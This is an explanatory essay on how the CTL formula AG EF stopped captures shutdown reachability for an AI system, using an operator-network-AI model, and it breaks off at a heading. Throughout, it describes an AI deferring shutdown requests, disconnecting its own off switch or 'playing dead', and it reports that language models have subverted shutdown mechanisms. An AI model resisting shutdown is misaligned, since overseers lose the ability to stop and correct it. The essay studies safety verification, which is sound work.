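# Whose choices make "shutdown stays reachable" true: the existential path quantifier and strategic alternatives

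## Branching futures and a small shutdown model

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system can change over time. Engineers use it with a model checker, a program that determines whether a formula is true of a finite model of a system. For an AI system that people must be able to turn off, an obvious formula to check is AG EF stopped, which means that from every situation the system can get into, some continuation leads to shutdown.

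Even if the model checker returns "true", shutdown happens only if someone asks for it, the request arrives, and the AI system obeys. None of these steps is part of the formula, so it can be true of a machine that always stops when someone presses a button, and also of a machine that can carry on every time.

The difference matters because some researchers want to base safety claims on formulas like these. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should carry a guarantee with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. The paper lists temporal logics among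 the possible specification languages and counts AI hardware with a provable remote kill switch among the easier near-term targets.

Such a guarantee covers only what the specification means, and specifications are hard to write. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents built on language models, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language were semantically correct. A careful human could also make a mistake with AG EF stopped, because the formula reads so much like the English sentence "it can always be stopped".

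### States, arrows and paths

A transition system is a set of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) defines it as a triple (S, R, P), where S is a finite set of states, R is the set of arrows, and P gives the basic facts that are true in each state, such as "stopped". The paper requires at least one arrow out of every state, so a state in which nothing more happens gets an arrow back to itself.

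A path is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that follows the arrows. Paths divide where two arrows leave a state, so all the paths from one starting state form a tree. Each branch is one complete history that the model allows. Two arrows out of a state mean that either transition may happen, but the arrows carry no probabilities. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest treating people in particular this way. The world model would list the ways a person might behave, and the verifier would have to check the specification against each of them.

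A real AI system must be simplified before it can be modelled with a handful of states. The natural state of a language-model agent is its whole transcript, every prompt, call and reply so far. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces the transcript with the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent holds write access, which leaves finitely many states. It also assumes that stopping is always possible and includes HALT among the permitted actions in every state, whereas the shutdown model below leaves that open. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the plan that an agent writes, in a restricted form of Python, before it acts. Points in the program become states and possible execution steps become arrows.

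### What the letters mean

AG EF stopped is a formula of computation tree logic, or CTL. The operators that matter here each have two letters. The first letter ranges over paths: A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". The second letter ranges over positions along a path: F means "at some point" and G means "at every point". The exact truth conditions at a state s are these:

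- EF p is true at s if there is a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with s₀ = s, and a number i ≥ 0, such that p is true at sᵢ.
- AF p is true at s if every path with s₀ = s has some i ≥ 0 such that p is true at sᵢ.
- AG p is true at s if, on every path with s₀ = s, p is true at sᵢ for all i ≥ 0.

Clarke and his co-authors read EF as "potentially" and AF as "inevitable". Both operators include the current state, so a state where p is already true satisfies both EF p and AF p.

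AG EF p applies the operator AG to the formula EF p. It is true at a state s when, for every path from s and every state t along that path, some path starting at t reaches p. The path that reaches p need not follow the rest of the original path after t. The formula is false at s exactly when the system can get from s to a state from which no path leads to p.

### Why possibility needs branching time

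CTL dates from a workshop in May 1981. It added an "until" operator to an earlier branching-time logic called UB, as Emerson and Halpern (1985) note in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*. Its original purpose was to construct programs. In *Design and Synthesis of Synchronization Skeletons using Branching-Time Temporal Logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1982) wanted to automatically derive the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes from a specification. The journal version, *Using branching time temporal logic to synthesize synchronization skeletons*, gives an algorithm that decides whether any model satisfies the specification formula. If so, the algorithm builds a finite model from which the programmer can read off the coordinating code. If not, the specification is inconsistent.

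In the rival approach, linear time, a formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies it when all of the system's paths do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives this built-in "all" as the reason linear-time logic cannot express possibility.

Computer scientists disagreed about whether that is a loss. Leslie Lamport, who favoured linear time for reasoning about concurrent programs, traced some of the early confusion to the ordinary words "always" and "eventually". In linear time they behave as they do in conversation, so if it doesn't always rain, it eventually stops raining. *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, Lamport's 1980 paper, takes its title from a difference that appears in branching time, where "sometime p" becomes AF p, "not never p" becomes EF p, and the two are no longer equivalent. For shutdown, EF requires only that some path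 reach it, which is much weaker than AF's requirement that every path does.

Emerson and Halpern's *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986) examined Lamport's argument and found its technical results sound but its general conclusion too sweeping. (Joseph Halpern also co-authored the 2024 guaranteed-safe proposal.) Their proof that no linear-time formula expresses EF p needs only two states, which we can call "on" and "off". From "on" the system may stay on or go to "off", and "off" is permanent, so EF off is true at "on". Suppose there were a linear-time formula q such that "every path satisfies q" was true exactly where EF off is. Then every path from "on" would satisfy q. If we delete the state "off", the system can only stay on. That one remaining path was already in the larger system, so it still satisfies q, and EF off should still be true at "on". But EF off is now false because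 there is no "off" state to reach, so no such q exists.

The same proof works for AG EF off with the same two states, since this formula is also true before the deletion and false after it. The proof relies on the fact that removing paths can make a claim that some path exists false, but a true claim about every path stays true.

Lamport had found this limitation too. He later pointed out, in *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998), that no linear-time formula means "always possibly P" for systems in general, but that for any particular system one can write a formula that is valid exactly when P is always possible. Linear-time tools can therefore prove possibility one system at a time.

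Reachable shutdown needs the existential quantifier E, but many practical checks do not. Nikolaou and her co-authors write their policies in CTL and note that linear time would have been enough for the examples in their paper, one of which is AF(done), the requirement that a plan terminates.

### Three choosers and four states

The smallest model that shows the difficulty has three choosers: an operator, who may press stop; a network, which carries the signal; and an AI, the system to be stopped. The model starts at "run".

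| State | Who chooses | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| run | operator | press (to "sent") or wait (stay at "run") |
| sent | network | deliver (to "received") or drop (back to "run") |
| received | AI | comply (to "stopped") or defer (back to "run") |
| stopped | nobody | remain at "stopped" forever |

The model has four states and seven arrows. Only one chooser moves at each state, so that chooser alone is responsible for the arrows leaving that state.

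The model includes a "defer" arrow because agents sometimes keep working after a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method for inserting a shutdown request into an agent's recorded work and observing whether the agent halts. When agents did not comply, their stated reasons included the priority of the task and doubts about whether the request was properly authorized.

The permanent "stopped" state is more of an idealisation. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may already have delegated work to another agent or scheduled a future action, and that stopping it could even trigger an action if a program is set to run when the agent's regular signal stops. In the model, "stopped" has to stand for a shutdown that has dealt with all of these.

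Three variants change what the AI or the network can do.

- In the cut-off model the AI has a third move at "received": it may go to a new state, "cut", which is permanent. This is an AI that can disconnect its own off switch.
- In the interlock model "received" always leads to "stopped". One can picture a hardware switch that removes power when the signal arrives, whatever the AI is doing.
- The wired model has the interlock and also a reliable line, so that "sent" always leads to "received". Neither the AI nor the network has any choice left.

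### Running the check

A model checker finds the states where EF stopped is true by working backwards. It labels "stopped", then repeatedly labels every state with an arrow into a labelled state until there are no more to label. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla showed that checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the formula's length times the total number of states and arrows, and in 1986 their program handled machines with several hundred states in seconds. The base model needs three rounds. "Received" gets a label because the AI may comply, then "sent" because the network may deliver, then "run" because the operator may press. Every state now has a label, so AG EF stopped is true.

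The result is the same in the interlock and wired models. They have fewer arrows, but they keep the ones that form the path from run to sent to received to stopped. A path that makes an EF formula true is called a witness path, and this one is a witness in all three models, even though they describe rather different machines.

In the cut-off model, the state "cut" never gets a label because its only outgoing arrow leads back to itself. The system can reach "cut" through a press, a delivery and a bad decision, so AG EF stopped is false. EF stopped alone is still true at "run", so the AG is needed to detect this serious failure, in which an AI can put itself permanently beyond shutdown.

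| Model | AG EF stopped | AF stopped at "run" | What the operator can bring about by pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | no certain result: the network may drop every signal, and the AI may defer every time |
| Interlock | true | false | shutdown as soon as one signal gets through, if one ever does |
| Wired | true | false | shutdown three steps after the decision to press |
| Cut-off | false | false | as in the base model, until the AI moves to "cut"; after that, nothing |

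The problem is in the first three rows. In the base model, an operator could press stop at every opportunity and the system could still cycle through "run", "sent" and "received" forever. In the wired model, a single press guarantees that the system stops. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the machine would want to know which of the two they had, but AG EF stopped is true of both.

In his later paper, Lamport asks what good it does to prove that a user might press the q key and that a q might then appear on the screen, given that everyone knows the user can press the key. He answers that the proof tells us little about the system but checks the model, which should allow for events that the system cannot prevent. By that standard, it is proper to check that the operator may press stop. But the AI can prevent compliance by doing something else, and AG EF stopped treats the operator pressing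 stop and the AI complying as the same kind of possibility.

### Why not demand that shutdown is inevitable?

Replacing E with A strengthens the requirement to AF stopped, which holds only if every path eventually reaches "stopped". This fails at "run" in all four models because the operator may keep waiting and never press the switch. The path run, run, run, … never reaches "stopped", however well the switch works.

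Changing the models to make AF stopped true would be a mistake, because if shutdown is inevitable, a system's owners cannot keep it running indefinitely. Inevitable termination is a sensible requirement for a plan that should finish its task and end, so AF(done) is fine in *CaMeLoT*, but it is a defect in a service that people rely on. Shutdown can also be dangerous. Dalrymple and his colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody should simply disable while the car is moving, and they ask for a backup system that can bring such a machine to a safe state first.

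Emerson and Halpern discuss the same problem for a process that waits for characters from a keyboard. The programmer cannot guarantee that anyone will type, so a correct program must allow the process to wait for ever and must also allow it to receive a character and handle it. Their specification includes both possibilities, as EG waiting (on some path it waits at every point) and EF trying (on some path it gets a character and tries to proceed). Without these two formulas, the requirement that on every path the process either waits for ever or proceeds would be met by a degenerate program in which the process never waits for ever. The operator at "run" is in the typist's position and may never act, so EG run should be true, and AF stopped contradicts it. A synthesis algorithm given only AF stopped could correctly return a machine that switches itself off after a minute.

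A more promising idea is to require that shutdown be inevitable only after somebody has asked for it. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla use a formula of this form for two processes that compete for a shared resource. In their example, whenever process 1 is trying to get access, it inevitably gets it. The shutdown version is AG(sent → AF stopped). It is true in the wired model and false in the other three, since a dropped signal returns the system to "run" and the operator may not try again. For a system with a reliable line and a hardware switch, this formula may be close to what an engineer wants.

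However, the formula has two weaknesses. If the "press" arrow is deleted, so that the operator has no working button, "sent" becomes unreachable and the formula is true because there is no case to test. Also requiring that "run" always has an arrow to "sent" fixes this, but only because the reader of the table knows that the arrows at "run" belong to the operator. If the AI controls that state instead and decides whether a stop request is ever sent, both formulas remain true even though the operator can do nothing.

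People want something between EF and AF. The operator should be free to leave the system running but able to bring it to "stopped" whatever the network and the AI do. Neither "some path" nor "every path" expresses this. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman describe it as a third question, whether one party can guarantee the result through its own choices, whatever everyone else chooses.

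## What EF asserts and what it leaves out

"The operator can stop it" and "some path leads to a stop" are different claims, but one identifiable step in model checking removes the distinction.

### The backward search

The backward search that decides EF p can be written as a rule for a growing set of states. If R is the set of arrows, the rule is:

- X₀ = the states where p is true
- Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ together with every state s such that (s, t) is in R for some t in Xₖ

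After k rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which p is at most k steps away. In a finite model, the search eventually runs out of states to add and ends. EF p is true in exactly the states in the final set.

On the base model the search goes like this:

| Round | State added | Arrow that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| start | stopped | none needed |
| 1 | received | (received, stopped) |
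| 2 | sent | (sent, received) |
| 3 | run | (run, sent) |

The model checker adds "received" in round 1 because the pair (received, stopped) is in R. That pair represents the AI complying in the base model and a hardware switch cutting the power in the interlock model, but the search adds "received" in round 1 either way. The base model also has an arrow from "received" back to "run", for an AI that defers, but it doesn't change the result because one arrow into the set is enough. Round 1 therefore doesn't depend on who controls the arrow or what else that party could have done.

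The information was already missing before the search began. A transition system in the sense of Clarke and colleagues has states, arrows and basic facts, but no record of who chooses. In their example of two competing processes, each transition is a step by exactly one of them. Whoever draws the graph therefore knows which process makes each move, but the finished structure does not include this information. Likewise, the "Who chooses" column in the table for the shutdown model is only a note for human readers. If we swap two of its entries, the AI decides at "run" whether to send a stop request and the operator decides at "received" whether to honour it. That system would be absurd, but every CTL formula would keep the same truth value.

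Lamport's explanation of "always possibly P" has the same gap. He says that at any point in any execution, it is possible to choose a continuation in which P eventually holds, but he doesn't specify who chooses. The gap is even clearer in his proof method. To prove that P is always possible, he writes a stricter version of the system, shows that any history of the original can continue under the stricter rules, and shows that the stricter system inevitably reaches P. In his example, each step of a system moves a number x up or down by one or, when x is zero, may instead move a second number y up or down by one. To prove that y can always become 17, he restricts the moves so that x heads for zero and then y heads for 17.

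For the base model, the stricter system is one where the operator always presses, the network always delivers and the AI always complies. Constructing this system proves that shutdown is always possible, but the person writing the proof chooses what all three do.

### Putting names on the witness path

A reader can easily restore the missing information by hand, labeling each step of a witness path for the EF formula with the name of whoever chooses it. A step gets no label if only one arrow leaves its state, because nobody chooses there. This path needs the help of every party named.

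Model checkers will usually supply the path. *A Framework for Counterexample Generation and Exploration* (2005) points out that explaining why a property fails is the same as explaining why its negation holds, so a witness for a formula is a counterexample to its negation. An engineer who wants a witness for EF stopped can therefore ask the tool to check that the system never stops. The check fails, and the tool returns the trace run, sent, received, stopped as the counterexample. *Efficient Generation of Counterexamples and Witnesses in Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gives an efficient way to produce such traces.

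The trick does not work for the full formula AG EF stopped. That formula is about every reachable state, so no single path can establish it, and each state needs its own witness. In the shutdown model there are few enough to list. The entries below are the parties who must make a helpful choice along the shortest path to "stopped":

| Starting from | Base | Interlock | Wired |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | operator, network, AI | operator, network | operator |
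| sent | network, AI | network | nobody |
| received | AI | nobody | nobody |

AG EF stopped is true in all three columns. In the base model, the path from "run" to "stopped" is press, deliver, comply, and a different party chooses each step. From "sent" onward, the path no longer depends on the operator, who has already done everything an operator can do.

If only the operator makes choices along a path to shutdown, the EF result is as good as a guarantee, because nobody else has a choice along the way. The result is harder to interpret when other agents also make choices on the path.

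The list of who makes each choice describes only one path, and the shortest path may be the one that depends most on others besides the operator. Suppose the machine in the base model also has a circuit breaker, and that to use it the operator must walk down the corridor, open a cabinet, grip the handle and pull. The operator takes all four of these steps alone. A tool that searches for the shortest trace will instead return the three-step path through the network and the AI, and an engineer who reads only that trace will underestimate what the operator can do alone.

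Some names on the list are harmless. For example, suppose an AI that receives the signal can either stop at once or save its work and then stop. It has a choice, so its name goes on the list, but both options end in shutdown. For each name other than the operator's, we therefore have to check what happens if that party acts differently. In the base model, a network that drops the signal or an AI that defers sends the system back to "run", and either can do so every time.

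### Two formulas for "always possible"

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 temporal-logic properties for systems in which AI agents delegate work to one another. Sixteen concern the host agent, which takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, hands these to other agents and tools, and assembles a reply. The other fourteen concern the lifecycle of a single sub-task.

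The last two host-agent properties, HP15 and HP16, are about reachability. In words, HP15 describes a reply from the host agent to the user as "always possible", and HP16 describes a plan of sub-tasks built by the language model the same way. But the formulas are EF(reply) and EF(plan), with no AG in front.

By the usual convention, a system satisfies a formula when the formula is true at its starting state. Plain EF(reply) therefore means that some path from the start includes a reply, and it places no condition on later states. A host agent that handles one prompt correctly, replies, and never accepts another satisfies HP15. It also satisfies HP1, the requirement that every request eventually gets a response, because there are no more requests after the first reply. It can satisfy all sixteen properties. AG EF(reply) is the formula that matches HP15's wording, and this host agent fails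 it.

The paper also describes reachability as getting from the current state to the goal without deadlocks or inescapable loops. AG EF would exclude an inescapable loop that contains no reply. EF allows such a loop as long as another branch avoids it. Similarly, EF stopped is true at "run" in the cut-off model even though the AI can disconnect itself.

When Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, they mean that formulas can have correct syntax but the wrong meaning. Their figures cover only translations by language models, but human specialists wrote HP15 for a paper about precise specification and didn't catch that it was missing two letters.

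Adding AG would fix the timing, but the formula still wouldn't name the agents whose choices the path depends on. On the path to a reply, the user submits a prompt and perhaps clarifies it. The host agent works out what the user wants, plans the sub-tasks and sends them out. Other agents and tools do the work and return results, which the host agent combines into an answer. So the reply is reachable provided that the host agent, among others, cooperates. For HP16, the language model itself takes the decisive step. This dependence matters a good deal for a shutdown but hardly matters for a reply, since no one expects an agent to answer without taking part.

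### Who can cancel a sub-task?

A sub-task in the same framework can end in a state named CANCELED, which is the nearest thing there to "stopped". According to the prose description, the user or an external entity (another agent or a tool) can put a sub-task into this state at various points in its life. Five of the fourteen sub-task properties mention it:

- TL1: every newly created sub-task eventually ends as completed, in error or canceled.
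- TL3: a sub-task for which the system has selected a fallback eventually moves to dispatching, canceled or failed.
- TL11: a canceled sub-task stays canceled.
- TL12 and TL13: "canceled" is one of the permitted next states after a failure, depending on whether a fallback exists.

None of these properties means that the user can cancel anything. Four of them permit cancellation as one of several outcomes, and TL11 applies only after cancellation has happened. All fourteen properties are claims about every path, so they remain true when paths are removed. An engineer could therefore take a system that satisfies all fourteen and remove every means of cancellation by deleting the transitions into CANCELED. The system would still satisfy them as long as each remaining state kept an outgoing transition.

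Several of the properties rule out cancellation. TL4 requires that a sub-task in the dispatching state, on its way to an external agent, always eventually reaches "in progress". Under TL11, a canceled sub-task stays canceled, so if anyone could cancel a sub-task during dispatching, TL4 would be false. The same reasoning applies to the two earlier steps, because TL2 requires a ready sub-task that needs an external agent to reach dispatching, and TL6 requires a waiting sub-task whose dependencies are satisfied to become ready. Together, these formulas mean that once a delegated sub-task's dependencies are in place, nobody may cancel it until another agent has begun the work. Adding a cancel button that worked throughout would make the system violate its specification. It seems unlikely that Allegrini and colleagues intended this.

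An obvious addition would be a reachability property, that from every unfinished state some path leads to CANCELED. This would expose the locked stretch, and it would be false if someone deleted the arrows. But it would still be true of a system where external agents could cancel sub-tasks and the user could not. The framework could represent this difference, because it defines each transition by a state and a triggering event, and "the user cancels" could be such an event. But the fourteen formulas refer only to states and conditions, not to whose action caused a transition.

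### What a failed check proves

AG EF stopped is useful mainly for what it shows when it is false: the system can reach a state from which no combination of choices, by anybody, leads to shutdown, so a more skilled operator or a more cooperative AI would not help. A true result leaves open whose help shutdown requires. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) makes a related distinction between a group's inability and an impossibility in the system as a whole. It proves that if all the players acting together cannot bring about some result at the next step, then every combination of their moves avoids it.

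Because EF ignores who makes each choice, it works very well as a test for bad states. Clarke and colleagues use it on their two competing processes to show that EF(both processes are using the resource) is false at the start. Nobody needs to know which process would have made the mistake, because no sequence of moves produces it. Ignoring who chooses becomes a problem when engineers use EF to check that a shutdown they want is available.

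The cut-off model shows what a failed check provides. AG EF stopped is true at a state exactly when that state cannot reach one where EF stopped is false, so a second backward search can find the states where AG EF stopped fails. The first search finds that EF stopped is false only at "cut". The second starts from "cut" and adds "received", then "sent", then "run". AG EF stopped is therefore true only at "stopped", which means that shutdown is guaranteed to stay reachable only after it has happened. The tool can also return the path run, sent, received, cut. Naming who makes each move is useful here as well, because it shows that the operator presses, the network delivers and the AI disconnects itself. In this model the AI can disconnect itself only after someone has tried to stop it. A designer might reasonably decide that this assumes too much and give the AI the same move at "run".

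Checking AG EF stopped also reveals a missing button, which checking the conditional requirement AG(sent → AF stopped) does not. If the "press" arrow is removed from the wired model, AG EF stopped becomes false, so both formulas are worth checking. Lamport gives a similar example of a cash machine, where a model in which the customer could not press a button would be wrong.

Hillel Wayne, a formal-methods consultant, describes the same use in *Proving What's Possible* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Computer Things. A check that a worker process in the "Retry" state always eventually leaves it can return "true" just because no worker can ever enter that state, so he also checks that "Retry" is reachable. He considers possibility properties less useful in general than claims that something bad cannot happen or that something good will. His two main tools do not directly support possibility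 properties, which he suspects is partly why he seldom notices them in real systems.

Where a tool does support the formula, the check is fast relative to the size of the model, and two backward searches take little longer than one. But the number of states typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description, as Alur and colleagues note. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion. Checking any stronger requirement on the same model faces the same growth, so this growth is not a reason to skip the simpler check.

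Stronger guarantees also require AG EF stopped. Suppose that at some state the operator can reach "stopped" whatever everyone else does. Then any particular behavior by the others results in a path that reaches "stopped", so EF stopped is true at that state. If the operator can do this at every reachable state, AG EF stopped is true. Probabilistic guarantees need the formula too, because a shutdown that no path reaches has probability zero. So if AG EF stopped is false, an engineer can give up on proving that the operator can always force a stop, and fix the design instead. However, a model may contain paths that the real system lacks, and such a path can make EF stopped true at a state from which the real system cannot reach "stopped".

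### From "possible" to "the operator can"

AG EF stopped is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for the operator to be able to stop the system from any situation. The base model satisfies it, yet its operator can press at every opportunity forever without stopping the system.

The error lies in reading "it is possible that the system stops" as "the operator can stop the system", not in the formula or the model checker, which gives the right answer about paths. The two readings are easy to confuse because English uses "can" for both. An exercise in *IA169 System Verification and Assurance*, a set of university lecture slides, asks students to write in CTL that "there is always an option to reset the system". The expected answer is presumably AG EF Restart, which a student can write without considering whose option it is. Wayne, who knows what the operators mean, explains the same pattern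 by writing that "we can make x happen again", although the formula doesn't mention any agent. Alur and colleagues more carefully call what EF expresses "collaborative possibility", because it requires only that all the parties together could produce the path.

Wayne's favourite example of a possibility property that matters is a man who cannot shut down his computer because the settings program keeps interrupting. Whether AG EF off holds for that computer depends on how one models the settings program. If the model lets the program quit when asked, a path to "off" exists from every state and the formula is true, even though the man still cannot shut down his computer.

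Inferring "the operator can" from "some path" requires an extra premise, that nobody else's choices could prevent the result. The premise is true in the wired model because nobody else has any choices. In the base model it is false at every state except "stopped". The clearest case is "received", where the operator has already pressed and the network has delivered. EF stopped is true there only because the AI has a move called "comply".

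## Paths that need the AI to cooperate

At "received", EF stopped would be true even of an AI that had never complied, provided that the model gave it the option.

The AI's cooperation is the most worrying kind of help that AG EF stopped can depend on. An operator needs the guarantee mainly for cases where the AI may not comply because it has a bug, a bad instruction or a goal that shutdown would frustrate. But the path that makes EF stopped true depends on the AI complying, so the check assumes the compliance that was in doubt.

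An unreliable network is a lesser problem than an AI that refuses to cooperate. Engineers can add a second line, and a bad line drops signals whether or not they are meant to stop the AI. But an AI's refusal may be a response to the request itself. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that several leading language models have sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

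### Four assumptions about the AI

The arrows at "received" list what the AI could do. A check also needs an assumption about which of these moves count.

| Assumption | Moves that count | Does the base model stop once the signal is received? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is friendly | any one helpful move is enough | yes |
| The AI follows a fixed, known policy | those that the policy selects | yes, if the policy is to comply |
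| The AI may make any move | all of them | not necessarily, since the AI may defer every time |
| The AI pursues its own goals | those that serve the goals | it depends on the goals |

EF makes the friendly assumption, which is the right one for finding design faults. But giving the AI extra ways to refuse doesn't affect whether EF holds. If we give the AI a hundred more moves at "received", all of which avoid shutdown, EF stopped is still true there because one move can still lead to shutdown.

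### A fixed, known policy

A policy is a rule that gives the AI's choice in each state. If we know the policy, we can delete the arrows it never selects and check AG EF stopped on the remaining graph, so the result applies to this particular AI. With the policy "always comply", the base model loses its "defer" arrow and becomes the same graph as the interlock model. With "always defer", it loses the "comply" arrow and the formula becomes false.

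*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models the AI's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a transition system in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. Shutdown is a set of states that the agent cannot leave. Actions that evade shutdown may exist, but a safe policy does not select them.

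Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, gave an early formal statement of what such a policy would have to do. In their setting the AI acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI acts again. H = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the AI and any agents it has created shut down, and U is how well things go for the person, with zero as a neutral level. A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

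- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If we intervene to make the person request shutdown, the system certainly shuts down.
- Vigilance: the policy ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect stopping to be better than continuing.
- Caution: the expected value of U, if the system shuts down, is at least zero.

The caution condition is included because an AI could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the expected value of U is not negative. When stopping would be better, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable.

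The definition also separates the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. An AI may decide to obey but be unable to stop an agent it created earlier. Or the person may pull the plug, which makes the AI's decision irrelevant, as in the interlock model.

A known policy can be good for people without leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says, but shuts down whenever that would benefit the user. If the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would fail to do so. A check of only the current policy's outcomes with the current user would miss this.

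The greater weakness is the assumption that the AI's choices are known. A language model's weights may be fixed, but nobody can list its choice for every possible transcript. Developers test it on some inputs and deploy it on others. Gunter and colleagues therefore ask when good behaviour survives a small change of setting. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible reward reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They show that in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best then reaches it in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that it doesn't "play dead". They also treat a language model as a fixed policy, with no assumption about its rewards, and bound how quickly its probability of not shutting down can rise as its inputs change.

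An agent plays dead when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can introduce such a state. In the shutdown model, we could add a state "idle", in which the machine looks switched off, with an arrow back to "run". AG EF stopped would remain true, since "run" still has a path to "stopped".

These results assume an agent that is already known to shut down, and their definition is more lenient than Carey and Everitt's. It allows an agent to resist for a while, or to influence the decision to stop it, as long as it shuts down later. An operator who needs the machine off promptly would want a stricter definition.

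### Any move at all

Some safety devices work regardless of what the system they protect is doing. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails. The paper proposes a similar safeguard for the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's decisions into file reads, tool calls and other actions.

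The proofs model the AI as a procedure with no body. The only assumption is that it returns some action from a fixed list, so the verifier must show that the framework behaves correctly for every possible sequence of those actions. Verification researchers call this "havoc" semantics. The requirement is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step, where s is the state before the step, a is the AI's action, e is the event that the framework lets through to the outside world, and s′ is the state after. The theorem is that Π holds at every step.

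The method was applied to PocketFlow, a small framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. The proof shows that an agent can read only files in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more steps than a set limit. It doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so a more capable or less well-behaved model cannot invalidate it. However, it covers only effects that pass through the framework, so it doesn't apply to any other route the agent has to the network. And if one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the guarantee rules out very little.

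All of these are safety properties, which require that nothing forbidden ever happens. A framework that rejected every action would satisfy them. None of them implies that a path to shutdown exists, let alone that the operator can cause it. The step limit comes closest because it restricts how long the agent can act, but it takes effect when the count runs out, not when the operator asks.

In the shutdown model, a havoc proof could still establish that no action available to the AI leads to "cut" and that none restarts the machine after "stopped". Letting the AI do anything and then checking EF stopped would not work, because the AI's possible moves include complying and EF needs only one path. Giving the AI more moves can only make EF stopped easier to satisfy at "received". Assuming the AI can do anything is useful only if the check requires a good result for all of its moves.

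### Moves that serve the AI's goals

A third option, between trusting the AI and assuming it might do anything, is to work out what it would do given its goals. Conitzer (2026) explores an unusual version of this in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, where the AI's primary goal is shutdown and useful work is its second choice if it cannot shut itself down.

The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, environments that limit what it can affect. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the inner one is deliberately weak so that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape it and reach an off switch. For example, if the designers worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it. An AI that gains web access can then visit the page and switch itself off.

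Conitzer also lists what a proof would have to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between the two levels before building anything stronger. That AI must immediately escape and press the switch, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Under these assumptions nobody creates a dangerous AI, but Conitzer acknowledges that the assumptions are strong. In particular, the AI might not pursue the goal as stated. If earlier training taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone shutdown until it had finished its secondary task.

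Benavoli and colleagues suggest a different goal, in which a shutdown instruction has absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task could compensate for disobeying. This fits the shutdown model better, because the AI stops when the operator asks rather than when it has become too capable. In both proposals, though, the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence that the AI has the intended goal.

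If we do know each agent's goal, rational verification can check which formulas hold when every agent pursues its goal sensibly. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a goal in linear-time logic and considers only the runs that can arise from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. The paper's tool, EVE, determines whether a formula holds on some or on every such run.

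Whether the shutdown model has an equilibrium that includes a shutdown depends on the AI's goal. Suppose the line in the base model is reliable, so that only the operator and the AI have choices, and the operator wants the machine to stop. If the AI's goal is never to stop, it can achieve this by always deferring, so no equilibrium includes a shutdown. If its goal is to stop, there is an equilibrium in which the operator presses and the AI complies. AG EF stopped is true in both cases because the graph is the same.

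Even with the helpful goal, not every equilibrium ends in shutdown. The operator may never press because the AI would always defer shutdown, and the AI loses nothing by planning to defer because the operator never presses. Neither gains by changing strategy alone. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) studies a version of the problem that avoids this by fixing one player's strategy and checking every rational response to it. If the operator's fixed strategy is to press at every opportunity, an AI that wants to stop will stop, since it can achieve its goal by complying.

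Rational verification can also require far more computation than CTL checking. Its main problems are complete for doubly exponential time when the goals and formulas are in full linear-time logic. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that the complexity falls to polynomial space, and in some settings to polynomial time, for a restricted language that can still express many requirements of the form "every request gets a response".

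### Is "any move" too pessimistic?

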